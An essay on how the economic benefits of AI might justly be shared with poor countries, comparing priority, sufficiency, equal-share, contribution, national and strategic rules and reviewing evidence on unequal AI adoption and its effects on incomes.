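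Rawls's duty of assistance also affects what a donor should send. He thought money is often essential but can't repair unjust institutions by itself. A donor who took the duty seriously might therefore start with whatever helps a state collect taxes, run schools and keep its courts honest. Some of that could be AI, though a frontier model won't help a court much if its judges take bribes.

Arguments from human rights apply the minimum to each person rather than to each society. In Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's account, everyone has a claim to goods such as adequate nutrition, health, education and shelter. People hold this claim first against their own state, but if the state fails them, the responsibility may pass to whoever is best able to help. These claims are "capped", meaning that they weaken as needs shrink and disappear once people have what they need.

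Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that AI is yet necessary for most human rights, with exceptions such as forecasting extreme weather. But they think technology can sometimes reach people when aid doesn't, citing telephones in low-income countries. For now, then, human rights give a poor family a much clearer claim to food or medicine paid for with AI profits than to AI itself.

### Counting people or measuring shortfalls

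Supporters of a minimum must still decide whom to help first when they can't bring everyone up to it. Some would bring as many people as possible up to the threshold. Frankfurt leaned towards this view, and the philosopher Dale Dorsey, whom Timmer quotes, holds that an outcome is better if more people reach the basic minimum, however people above or below it fare.

If the threshold is $3 a day, or $1,095 a year, lifting someone to it costs $95 if they have $1,000 a year and $395 if they have $700. A budget of $9,500 would therefore lift 100 people from $1,000 to the threshold, but only 24 people from $700. It could instead give $95 each to 100 people who have $700, which would help them without lifting any of them to the threshold.

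Each option reduces the total dollar shortfall by almost the whole budget, so comparing totals doesn't settle the choice. A rule that favours the poorest has to give extra weight to deep shortfalls. One common way is to square each person's shortfall before adding, as in a poverty index that the economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke published in 1984.

| Use of $9,500 | People lifted to the line | Fall in total shortfall | Fall in total squared shortfall |
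|---|---|---|---|
| Lift people from $1,000 | 100 | $9,500 | 0.9 million |
| Lift people from $700 | 24 | $9,480 | 3.7 million |
| Give $95 each to 100 people on $700 | 0 | $9,500 | 6.6 million |

An official who counts the people below the minimum ranks the options in the order listed, best first, while one who adds up their squared shortfalls ranks them in reverse. If wellbeing is the logarithm of income, a utilitarian also ranks them in reverse, because total wellbeing is 9.1, 10.7 and 12.7 respectively. So in this example, counting people does less for the poorest than utilitarianism does, even though utilitarianism gives their wellbeing no extra weight.

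Judging policies only by how many people reach the minimum can justify taking money from people far below it. If taking $95 from someone on $700 and giving it to someone on $1,000 lifted the second person to the minimum, the number of people with enough would rise. Dorsey calls such cases "upward transfers". Casal and other critics have raised this sort of objection, but it doesn't affect Crisp, who gives more weight to people further below the minimum.

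Counting how many people fall below a minimum makes more sense when falling just short is as bad as falling far short, as in Frankfurt's medicine example. That isn't true of a minimum income of $3 a day, because someone on $2.90 lives much better than someone on $1.90 and not noticeably worse than someone on $3.

The same choice arises between countries. A fund that promised to lift as many people as possible out of extreme poverty would have reason to work where most poor people are just below the line, and to avoid places where war or drought has left them far below it. The World Bank's figure of 811 million people in extreme poverty is also a headcount, so it wouldn't change if someone's income rose from $1 a day to $2.90, which is still below the line.

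### Where to set the line

The $3 line is convenient because statisticians already measure incomes against it. But someone on $4 a day with no clinic or school nearby doesn't have enough in any sense these philosophers would recognise. Martha Nussbaum, whose work Knight discusses, sets the minimum in terms of ten capabilities, including bodily health and the ability to live a life of normal length. A line based on health and schooling would be closer to her minimum but harder to apply, since someone would have to decide what to do about a child who reads well but has untreated malaria.

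Crisp's threshold is far higher. He thinks compassion is still warranted for people who have everything they need but are very poor in a society of flourishing people. He suggests that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being. Average life expectancy is below eighty in every low-income country, so most people there would fall below his threshold, and so would many people in rich countries.

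Both a low line and a high one cause problems. If the line is at $3 a day, the negative claim implies that it doesn't matter whether an AI windfall goes to someone on $1,200 a year or to a billionaire. If the line is as high as Crisp's, absolute priority means that a small benefit to someone with 79 good years outweighs any benefit to people with 81. Casal and other critics suspect that sufficientarians make their view look plausible by leaving the threshold vague.

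Access to AI would be a poor measure of who has enough, though AI companies might prefer to define the minimum that way because they could supply it themselves. A farmer with a free chatbot but no clean water would meet the minimum, while a Norwegian pensioner who refuses to use computers would fall below it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also cite a figure of two billion people who lack the internet access they would need to use AI.

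Access to AI could become part of the minimum, as literacy did, if banks, clinics and employers stopped dealing with people in any other way. The economist Amartya Sen explained in 1983 why richer societies tend to need higher poverty lines. The ability to take part in ordinary life without shame may be the same everywhere, but it takes more possessions where everyone else has more. On this reasoning, people can come to need new things, such as AI, to live the kind of life they were already entitled to.

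A more ambitious argument is that the minimum itself rises as technology improves. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that what people can claim as a basic right depends partly on what the technology of their time makes possible. If AI helped to produce a cheap cure for a disease that kills children, a child without the cure would fall below the new minimum. This seems the strongest reason for raising the minimum, because the new technology also makes it cheaper to bring people up to it.

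Comparison with others is a weaker reason to raise the minimum. The philosopher Robert Huseby, who sets the threshold at contentment, thinks people find it harder to be content when many others are much better off. Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, proposes two thresholds, a fixed one like Crisp's and a moving one based on relative fairness. Crisp himself asks whether the people of Beverly Hills would still have enough if trillions of beings elsewhere had far better lives. He admits that this is hard to know, but keeps his threshold of eighty good years of life. If the minimum rose whenever the richest pulled ahead, supporting it would be hard to distinguish from caring about equality.

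### If AI makes the world much richer

Today, prioritarians and sufficientarians who set the minimum at $3 a day would send most aid to the same people. Both would help someone on $700 a year before someone on $60,000. They disagree in unusual cases, such as when 96% of the money meant for the person on $700 goes missing. A prioritarian with k = 1 would then give to someone on $3,000 instead. A sufficientarian who gave absolute priority to people below the line would still give to the poorer person, as long as more than a trivial benefit got through.

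Prioritarians and sufficientarians disagree more as the amount of money available grows. If all 811 million people in extreme poverty had $700 a year, bringing them up to $1,095 would take about $320 billion a year in price-adjusted dollars, excluding delivery costs. With $100 billion to give, the two groups would have little to disagree about. With $1 trillion, $680 billion would remain after closing the gap. Prioritarians would go on to help the people just above the line, while strict sufficientarians would have no fairness-based reason to do so.

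If AI made everyone ten times richer, the person on $700 would have $7,000 and the person on $60,000 would have $600,000. Nobody in this example would then be below $1,095, so a sufficientarian with a fixed line there would have no one left to bring up to it. A prioritarian with k = 1 would still count a dollar to the poorer person about 7,300 times as much as a dollar to the richer one, because that weighting depends only on the ratio of their incomes, but a dollar to either person would count only a hundredth as much as before.

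If the threshold had also risen tenfold, to $10,950, the person on $7,000 would be proportionally as far below it as before, and the two views would again agree that this person comes first. Neither change would affect Rawls's duty of assistance, which ends once a country can sustain decent institutions. A country that still couldn't do so would be owed assistance even at ten times its old income.

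## Other rules for dividing the benefits

Priority for the worst off and a guaranteed minimum both divide AI's gains by need. Other rules divide them by common ownership, by contribution, by citizenship, or by what the giver gets in return. Suppose an American AI company has $100 billion to give away. It could give about $123 to each of the 811 million people in extreme poverty, $12.50 to everyone alive, or about $290 to each American. If the company wanted to buy cooperation on AI safety, it might do best to spend all the money on China.

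### Something for everyone

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births and kept them secret for more than three generations. In 1959 a Volvo engineer, Nils Bohlin, invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use the design for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use these cases to introduce what they call the Central Claim, that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies. A formal opportunity isn't enough, because a woman in rural Chad who may legally use a chatbot but has no phone signal doesn't benefit from it.

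Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments for this claim. Their argument from human rights covers only basic needs, but their argument from beneficence has no such limit. If developers can do something extraordinarily good for others at little cost to themselves, they ought to, even if the others aren't desperate. A critic will object that frontier models are very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small compared with the possible gain, though they concede that some philosophers consider the absolute cost instead.

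The argument from birthplace would also still apply if nobody were poor, because its premise is that unchosen inequality is unfair in itself. One such inequality is that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country.

One remaining argument is that AI developers owe something back because they draw on a "global tree of knowledge", which includes centuries of mathematics as well as today's schools, power grids and public data. The other is that the world economy runs on coercive and partly unjust rules, so those who profit from it have a duty to help put things right. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't say whether either duty has a limit. The debt for knowledge doesn't depend on need, so it would presumably remain after poverty ended. The duty to make up for unjust rules should fade if the rules become just.

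The Central Claim requires that everyone get something significant and that the benefits not be kept exclusively for some, but it doesn't require putting the poorest first. Some people can be owed more than others because they need more or contributed more. A scheme that gave Norwegians more than Chadians could satisfy the claim if the Chadians' share was still significant.

The claim is also fairly easy for a company to accept. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who both work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names, say ordinary sales can satisfy it where prices don't exclude people, though they doubt that markets alone will be enough.

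A stricter rule would give each person the same amount. This makes most sense if people own something in common. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that the uncultivated earth belongs to everyone, and the philosopher Hillel Steiner proposes a Global Fund to compensate people for natural resources that others have taken, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013). Alaska already pays every resident, rich or poor, a yearly dividend from its oil revenue, typically $1,000 to $2,000. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova proposes extending the idea to AI, with regular payments to individuals around the world.

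But people built AI models, whereas Alaska's oil occurred naturally. Defenders of a dividend can reply that calculus is as much an inheritance as oil, since nobody alive made it. However, training a model on a mathematics textbook, unlike burning oil, leaves just as much mathematics for everyone else. Common ownership is therefore a stronger argument for equal shares in the minerals and land that AI uses than for equal shares in its profits.

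Equal shares would also send only about $10 billion of the $100 billion to people in extreme poverty, because they are a tenth of the world's population. But nobody would have to work out who is poor, and everyone would have a reason to protect a fund that pays them. The $12.50 each person received would also raise poor people's incomes by a larger percentage, adding 1.8% to an income of $700 and 0.02% to one of $60,000.

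A trust can combine equal ownership with priority for the poorest. The proposed Windfall Trust would hold assets for all living people but pay the poorest first, creating a steadily rising income floor, according to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*. If the fund never grew large enough, people above the floor would never receive anything from their share.

Klinova, who leads work on AI for humanitarian and development purposes at the UN's innovation lab, objects that redistribution relies on powerful actors staying willing to share. Alaska can cut or suspend its dividend in a budget crisis. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects those payments, but no comparable body of law exists globally.

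Many people seem to accept both the common inheritance argument and priority for the poor. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. The most popular reason for sharing AI's benefits, chosen by 46%, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge. Yet 64% would serve the poorest regions first, even where AI hadn't caused the poverty. The respondents were recruited online and two-thirds were under 35, so they don't represent the world's population, especially its poorest people.

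### Reward for contribution

People who think rewards should match contributions will start with those who built the technology. Researchers spent years on ideas that might have failed, and investors risked their money. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a distribution is just if people acquired their property fairly and exchanged it voluntarily, whatever pattern results. On this view, if an AI company paid its engineers, chip suppliers and electricity providers the prices they agreed to, its profit belongs to its owners. They may give it to the poor, and perhaps they should, but nobody may force them to.

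The argument from shared knowledge challenges this directly, since AI companies rely on the ideas of people they never paid, such as Leibniz. Nozick replied to arguments of this kind by imagining neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running a day's entertainment. He thought that someone who had enjoyed the broadcasts but never agreed to the scheme wouldn't have to give up a day when their turn came, because people can't put others in debt by giving them benefits they didn't ask for.

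Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that AI developers collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it, unlike a neighbour who passively overhears a broadcast. They add that Nozick was asking what others may enforce, so giving nothing back could still be unfair.

This distinction between passive and active use seems too broad. A plumber who learns the trade from library books also uses public knowledge actively and earns a living from it, but few people think the plumber owes the world anything beyond taxes. Perhaps the scale of the AI companies' use makes the difference, but then the argument needs an account of how the debt grows with scale. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how much anyone is owed.

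Rewarding contribution needn't favour the companies, because many other people contributed too. Gizmodo reports that a bill from US senator Bernie Sanders would pay Americans $1,000 a year and accuses a few oligarchs of having "essentially stolen the creative work of hundreds of millions of people". Kenyans and Indians whose writing ended up in the training data contributed in the same way, so this reasoning doesn't justify paying only Americans. Rewarding contribution wouldn't do much for the poorest, though, because people with no internet access have produced very little data, and a payment per page of text would go mostly to those with spare time and a widely used language.

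Payments for minerals would come closer to reaching the least advantaged countries. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which is both a low-income country and an LDC, mines much of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronics. But paying the Congolese state would not necessarily reward Congolese miners. Pogge complains that international rules let whoever controls a territory sell its resources, however they treat the inhabitants. The philosopher Leif Wenar argues that a country's resources belong to its people, and that a regime that sells them without the people's consent is stealing.

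A rule that divided AI's benefits strictly by contribution would give nothing to a newborn in Chad, who has contributed nothing to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh avoid this result partly by arguing that nobody can trace who contributed what, so the practical course is to make sure that everyone benefits. That argument is reasonable for adults whose contributions are hard to measure, but it covers the newborn only if some of the money counts as investment in future knowledge or as a return on common resources. A supporter of the contribution rule could also say that it settles who has earned the profits, and that the child's claim is to receive help.

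Another reason to let innovators keep a large share, whether or not they deserve it, is to preserve their incentive to innovate. If a 10% levy on $1 trillion of AI profits caused those profits to shrink by a fifth, a fund for the poorest would still collect $80 billion, but poor people would lose whatever the missing innovation would have brought them. The libertarian philosophers Bas van der Vossen and Jason Brennan go further, predicting that economic freedom does more for the poor than policies meant to reduce inequality. Concern for incentives limits how much a fund can sensibly take, but it doesn't determine who should receive the money.

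The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. This supports the idea that inventors already share a great deal without being required to, but it also suggests that the gains go to people who can afford the product.

### Duties at home first

If a firm in Ohio replaces a paralegal with AI, American law allows the dismissal, gives the resulting profit to the firm's owners, and continues to tax her whether she likes it or not. The philosopher Michael Blake argues that a state has to justify this kind of coercion to everyone who lives under it, and that a fair distribution of income is part of the justification. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses his job to the same software lives under Philippine law. On Blake's view, he has a claim to a decent life, but no claim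 against Americans to a fair share of what they have.

Nagel, who imagined the family choosing between the city and the suburb, thinks citizens also in a sense make their own laws. He describes each member of a society as "one of those in whose name its authority is exercised" (quoted in Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice*, 2018). Citizens are partly responsible for the inequalities their laws produce, so they can demand a reason to accept them.

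David Miller starts from the idea that a nation is a community. Like Rawls in his example of the two countries, he objects that constant redistribution would undo the results of each nation's own choices.

Several American proposals follow this pattern. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies. The need at home could be serious. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) warn that people with few savings might be unable to support themselves if AGI (AI that can do most human work) took many people's jobs.

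Critics reply that coercion also happens across borders. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel point out that no poor country can realistically refuse the rules of the World Trade Organization. *Coercion and (Global) Justice* distinguishes coercion by a particular agent, such as a state that invades another, from coercion by a system of rules that enough agents support. Valentini argues there that the world economy coerces people in the second way, so it must meet standards of socio-economic justice just as a state must.

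This objection is quite strong for AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described an American rule on the sale of advanced chips and the storage of model weights that covered every country in the world. The Trump administration dropped it before it took effect, but a Kenyan company refused chips under a similar rule would be subject to American power without a vote in America. Blake would say that stopping someone at a border, or refusing them a sale, is a different kind of coercion from governing their whole economic life and needs a different justification. Nagel would say that nobody asks the Kenyans to accept the rule as their own. The Pomona College notes object that Nagel's answer seems to imply that people under a dictatorship, who have no part in making the laws, have a weaker claim to equality than citizens of a democracy, which looks backwards.

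Even if citizens have stronger claims to equality on each other than on foreigners, those claims don't necessarily come before the needs of people in extreme poverty. Nagel himself accepts a duty to help people who face starvation. Suppose the paralegal's income falls to $30,000. If wellbeing is the logarithm of income, an extra dollar adds about 43 times as much wellbeing for someone on $700 as for the paralegal. An American who counted a compatriot's wellbeing ten times as much as a foreigner's would still do better to send the dollar abroad, provided at least a quarter of it arrived.

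Supporters of duties at home can object that the state owes the paralegal a debt, and that a debt should be paid even when the money would do more good elsewhere. Someone who owes $100 to a comfortable neighbour, for example, shouldn't give it to charity instead. This is a good reply, but it only supports retraining and a decent income for people whom the state's own rules have harmed. The American proposals also include a dividend for every citizen, even those whom AI has made richer.

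Such dividends are also expensive. Paying $1,000 a year to every American would cost about $340 billion, slightly more than the $320 billion needed to raise everyone in extreme poverty to the poverty line, assuming they each have $700 a year now. And if each state supports only its own people, the worker in Manila depends on a government with much less AI revenue to share. Yelizarova notes that the countries most exposed to disruption from AI often lack the tax base to soften its effects.

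### Benefits as a bargaining tool

A government may also give benefits to whoever can offer the most in return, and its reasons need not be purely selfish. If a race to build powerful AI ended in catastrophe, a farmer in Malawi would suffer along with everyone else, so she could gain more from a deal that prevented the catastrophe than from any dividend.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost each person in extreme poverty ten years' income at $700 a year, or $7,000. Dividing the $100 billion among them would give each person $123. In plain dollars, spending it on a deal with a rival state would be better for them if the deal reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1.8 percentage points. A prioritarian would accept a smaller reduction, because prioritarians give more weight to such deep losses. We would need evidence to know whether spending money can reduce the chance at all.

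Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers how the United States could share AI's benefits strategically. It could give rivals AI systems that are mainly useful for defence, in exchange for credible promises to stop the most dangerous AI development. It could also offer money and military protection to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, to secure the chip supply. Either deal might give the US enough of a lead to slow down and work on safety, but either would put a powerful or prosperous recipient ahead of the LDCs. Justen also supports sharing to improve welfare and equality, and presents strategic sharing as an addition to it, but money spent on one is not available for the other.

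Some states would want power as well as benefits. Justen calls transfers "power-sharing" when they significantly change the balance of power between giver and recipient, such as giving another state a frontier model's weights or a veto over how the US deploys its systems. Monitored access to a model one to three generations old might persuade an ally to tighten its rules. China would probably want more before giving up its own frontier programme, because the US could cut off that access at any time.

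*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a scheme under which poorer countries do better. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep advanced chips away from states that might undermine the agreement. The shared benefits would compensate members for the cost of the rules. States that gain most from AI would have to contribute, and the benefits would go "especially to member states in the Global South". Those states could choose between subsidised models, computing capacity, cash and other help.

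Because this sharing is conditional, a poor country that stays outside gets nothing and could also lose access to chips. *Chips for Peace* would admit most states that accept the rules. The Secure Chips Agreement proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would likewise bar states from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified their regulation. A government willing to comply but without trained regulators might not be certified.

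So far, strategic sharing has mostly favoured rich countries. The American chip rule placed almost no restrictions on a small group of close allies, all of them rich. Israel and Qatar, both high-income countries, joined an American-led AI framework in January 2026, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026).

Allocating benefits according to how much cooperation a country can offer favours the countries that could cause the most trouble. Justen recognises that states might speed up their AI programmes to gain benefits for slowing them down. Chad has no programme to slow down, so it has little to offer in exchange. Wiaterek and Snoeij accept that sharing on American terms may achieve something in the short run, but they would prefer poorer countries to bargain together, perhaps led by India, since AI companies badly want access to its market.

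Supporters of strategic sharing can answer that safety rules work best when every country follows them, because a reckless developer could otherwise move to wherever the rules are weakest. On this view, it would be worth sharing benefits with even a small state to get its agreement. But the US and its allies control the supply of chips, so they could cut off a small state instead. The more effective that control is, the less they need to offer the poorest countries.

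O'Keefe also warns that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep its chips and model weights. It is therefore safest to share things the giver can take back, but this creates the kind of dependency that Wiaterek and Snoeij object to. Cash is an exception, since it leaves the recipient free to choose and gives away no dangerous technology.

### Where the positions part

Each rule rests on a value that evidence can't settle, but what it recommends also depends on facts.

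| Rule | Value it rests on | Fact that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for the worst off | A gain matters more the worse off its recipient is | How much of the help reaches the poorest people |
| A minimum for everyone | Falling short of enough has a special urgency | How many people remain below the line as AI spreads |
| Something for everyone, or equal shares | Everyone has a claim, whatever their need | Whether markets already bring real benefits to everyone |
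| Reward for contribution | People are entitled to what they produce or fairly trade for | How much sharing reduces innovation |
| Duties at home first | Citizens owe each other more than they owe outsiders | Who loses work to AI, and whether their own state can help |
| Strategic value | Security comes before fair division | Whether benefits change what other states do |

Some of these disagreements would shrink if certain facts held. If AI's benefits spread quickly to poor countries through ordinary trade, the Central Claim would require little beyond that trade, and libertarians would have nothing to object to. Prioritarians would still want to send more to whoever remained worst off. If hardly any of the money sent to the poorest countries reached them, prioritarians might prefer funding malaria research in a rich country to paying a dividend in a poor one, while believers in equal ownership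 would insist on a better way to pay the owners.

People can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about what justifies it. Suppose a deal with China halved the risk of an AI catastrophe but used up all the money available. A prioritarian could support it for the sake of people in Chad, and an American official could support it for the sake of Americans. Someone who thinks the people of Chad own a share of AI's gains might support it too, but would consider the money a loan from them that still had to be repaid.

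## Whether AI's benefits reach poor countries without sharing

If markets already bring AI to poor countries, schemes to share its benefits may be redundant. Good evidence supports this objection. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States, but within six months half came from middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. The lag between rich and poorer countries in taking up new technologies has also shrunk, from about 80 years for the steam engine to 40 for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet.

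But middle-income countries vary widely. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam led the group's use of ChatGPT in mid-2025, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). None of the four is a low-income or least developed country.

### How unevenly people use AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in a given period. It compares the Global North with the Global South, roughly the richer and poorer countries. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives Microsoft's figures for the following quarter in *Microsoft Report* (2026).

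| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries as widening, and in percentage points it is. But the ratio between them has barely changed, because use has grown by about a quarter in both groups since early 2025.

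Microsoft bases the estimates on usage data from its own products and adjusts that data for device ownership and internet access. The estimates are probably least reliable where most people go online with a cheap phone. Someone who asked a single question also counts the same as someone who uses AI all day.

Microsoft also reports that 89% of people in the Global South have electricity, 66% have internet access and 48% have digital skills, compared with 98%, 90% and 70% in the Global North. If all AI users have digital skills, about 32% of people with those skills use AI in the South and 39% in the North. On this rough calculation, the lack of these basics accounts for most of the gap in AI use.

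That can't be the full explanation in the poorest countries. Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, used website traffic to estimate the share of internet users who were on ChatGPT. By April 2025 it was nearly 25% in high-income countries, 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. The estimates cover only people who were already online, and ChatGPT has a free version, so something else must have held back use in the poorest countries. Slow connections, expensive data and poor support for local languages are plausible reasons. Website traffic probably misses many people who use apps, and the figures are more than a year and a half old, but neither problem is likely to explain a 35-fold difference.

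Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, found that a country with 1% higher income per person tends to use Claude 0.7% more per person. A country with a tenth of another's income per person would then use Claude about a fifth as much per person. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, used Anthropic's data to show that the pattern doesn't hold among middle-income countries. A link is harder to see within a narrow range of incomes, but the result suggests that middle-income governments can increase adoption without waiting for their countries to get richer.

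Some earlier evidence was more encouraging. In *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries*, Andersson Lipcsey (2024) studied trade links, joint research and knowledge transfers between firms in sixteen lower-middle-income countries, and found that the gap with developed countries was large but closing. He left out low-income countries because they lacked the data. But in July 2026 a UN panel warned that AI's rapid and uneven spread may worsen global inequality (Irish Examiner, *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, 2026).

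### What that use is worth

Two countries with the same number of users can gain very different amounts. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper, estimated the value of the time AI saves. They matched a sample of a million Claude conversations from February 2026 to work tasks. Modifying software, for example, saves about 3.2 hours per conversation, and answering a customer's question saves about 0.3 hours. For each task, Fan and Nguyen multiplied the hours saved by local wages, then scaled the result up to cover all chatbots.

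The time saved was worth 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income countries. Low wages can't explain much of this difference, because they reduce GDP as well as the value of the time saved.

The method has serious weaknesses. Claude estimated the hours saved, and it has historically had more software engineers among its users than its competitors have. The scaling also assumes that users of other chatbots are distributed across countries in the same way as Claude's. If people in poor countries prefer free or cheap rivals, the method underestimates their gains. Some evidence suggests they do. The Decoder reports, from Microsoft's data, that use of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek is two to four times higher in Africa than elsewhere. Correcting for a difference of that size would still leave most of the 42-fold gap between the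 richest and poorest groups.

Fan and Nguyen also found that the gains go mostly to highly paid people, especially in poor countries. In Tanzania, almost all the time saved was in professional occupations, which employ fewer than 5% of workers. Part of this may be an artefact, because Anthropic withholds data on any task with too few conversations in a country. In a small market, scattered questions from shopkeepers and farmers would therefore be missing from the figures. Still, probably few Tanzanian farmers use Claude.

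### What access costs

The $20 monthly subscription that Dennis and colleagues priced in January 2025 would still take at least a fifth of average income in a low-income country, and 34% of an annual income of $700. OpenAI launched a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, or about $55 a year. That would take 8% of a $700 income, the same share as an American earning $60,000 would spend by paying about $4,700.

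Most people don't need a subscription, though. The leading chatbots have free versions, and developers can build services on open-weight models without paying for a licence. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Daniel Björkegren and colleagues studied 469 teachers in Sierra Leone who used a chatbot on WhatsApp. They put the chatbot's total cost at $0.30 per thousand answers, or about $1.10 a year for someone asking ten questions a day. Loading a thousand web search results cost $2.41 in mobile data alone.

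A basic text chatbot is therefore affordable for nearly anyone who already has a phone, somewhere to charge it and a signal, but many people don't have all three. According to Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025), nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to take part in the AI economy.

Price still matters for more demanding uses. Free versions usually limit access to the most capable models, which becomes a bigger disadvantage as AI gets better at doing whole jobs instead of answering questions. Open-weight models could partly make up for this, but the World Bank reports that their share of notable new models has been falling since 2020.

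### How AI could change incomes

AI could raise incomes in poor countries most directly by making expertise cheaper. A nurse with a good diagnostic tool can do some of a specialist's work, which is worth more where specialists are scarce. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that AI could make 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries. Only 4.5% of jobs in the poorer countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in the richer ones. All of these figures are estimates of AI's potential effects rather than its current ones.

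Poor countries could also lose their main advantage in trade, cheap labour. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021). Countries such as South Korea and China grew rich partly by selling goods made by low-paid workers. If machines can do the same work, low wages attract fewer factories, and countries that haven't yet industrialised may be unable to grow rich in the same way.

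Suppose a call centre in Manila pays its workers $400,000 a year, and its American client replaces it with software that costs $100,000. The client saves $300,000 and the AI company collects $100,000. The Philippines loses $400,000 of export income, and its government can't easily tax either of them. World output may well rise, since the workers can do something else, but the Philippines is worse off unless they find work that pays nearly as much.

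Trade can also bring gains. Developing countries supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems, though the leading exporters among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, none of which is a low-income country. Cheaper software and services should benefit the countries that import them, including the poorest. But in a 2023 literature review, *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics*, Andersson Lipcsey found broad agreement that AI's wealth would go mainly to developed countries, partly because production would move back there and poorer countries would lose bargaining power.

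In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing countries. Both groups grow faster, but the developing countries' lead in growth shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. If the smaller lead persisted, developing countries' total output would take about 56 years to double relative to that of advanced economies, instead of 25. The developing-country figures are averages for a group that includes China and India, so they are weak evidence about growth in a country like Chad.

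Other projections are similar. Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF estimated in *The Global Impact of AI* (2025) that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Their model accounts for how much of each country's work AI can affect, how well prepared the country is, and whether it can get the technology. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) suggests that AI could add around two percentage points to yearly growth in Asia and the Pacific, but warns that it could also reverse decades of narrowing inequality between countries. Korinek and Stiglitz make a theoretical argument and do not give a forecast.

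The World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the expected difference in productivity gains to wider adoption in advanced economies. Sharing could help with that part but could do much less about the rest, because an economy of small farms has less work for a language model to do.

Call centres are an early test of the more pessimistic predictions, and so far the losses are modest. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who leave call centres for similar office or sales work usually earn less. Yet the Philippine industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to figures from its own association reported in The Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it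 still growing?* (2026).

Freelancers may be faring worse. The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to developing countries on one large online platform fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. It also cites studies that find no effect on outsourcing and others that suggest AI could increase it. In India, generative AI reduced job postings in the most exposed office occupations, mainly for beginners. The people who do all these jobs are well educated by local standards, so those who lose first from AI in poor countries are mostly not the poorest.

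### What trials of AI tools have found

Field trials test whether people benefit from getting an AI tool. In a five-month experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly gave some an AI adviser on WhatsApp and others an ordinary business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those that had been struggling did about 8% worse. The World Bank attributes the difference to stronger owners' greater skill at choosing and applying advice. On this evidence, giving everyone the same chatbot could widen inequality among the poor.

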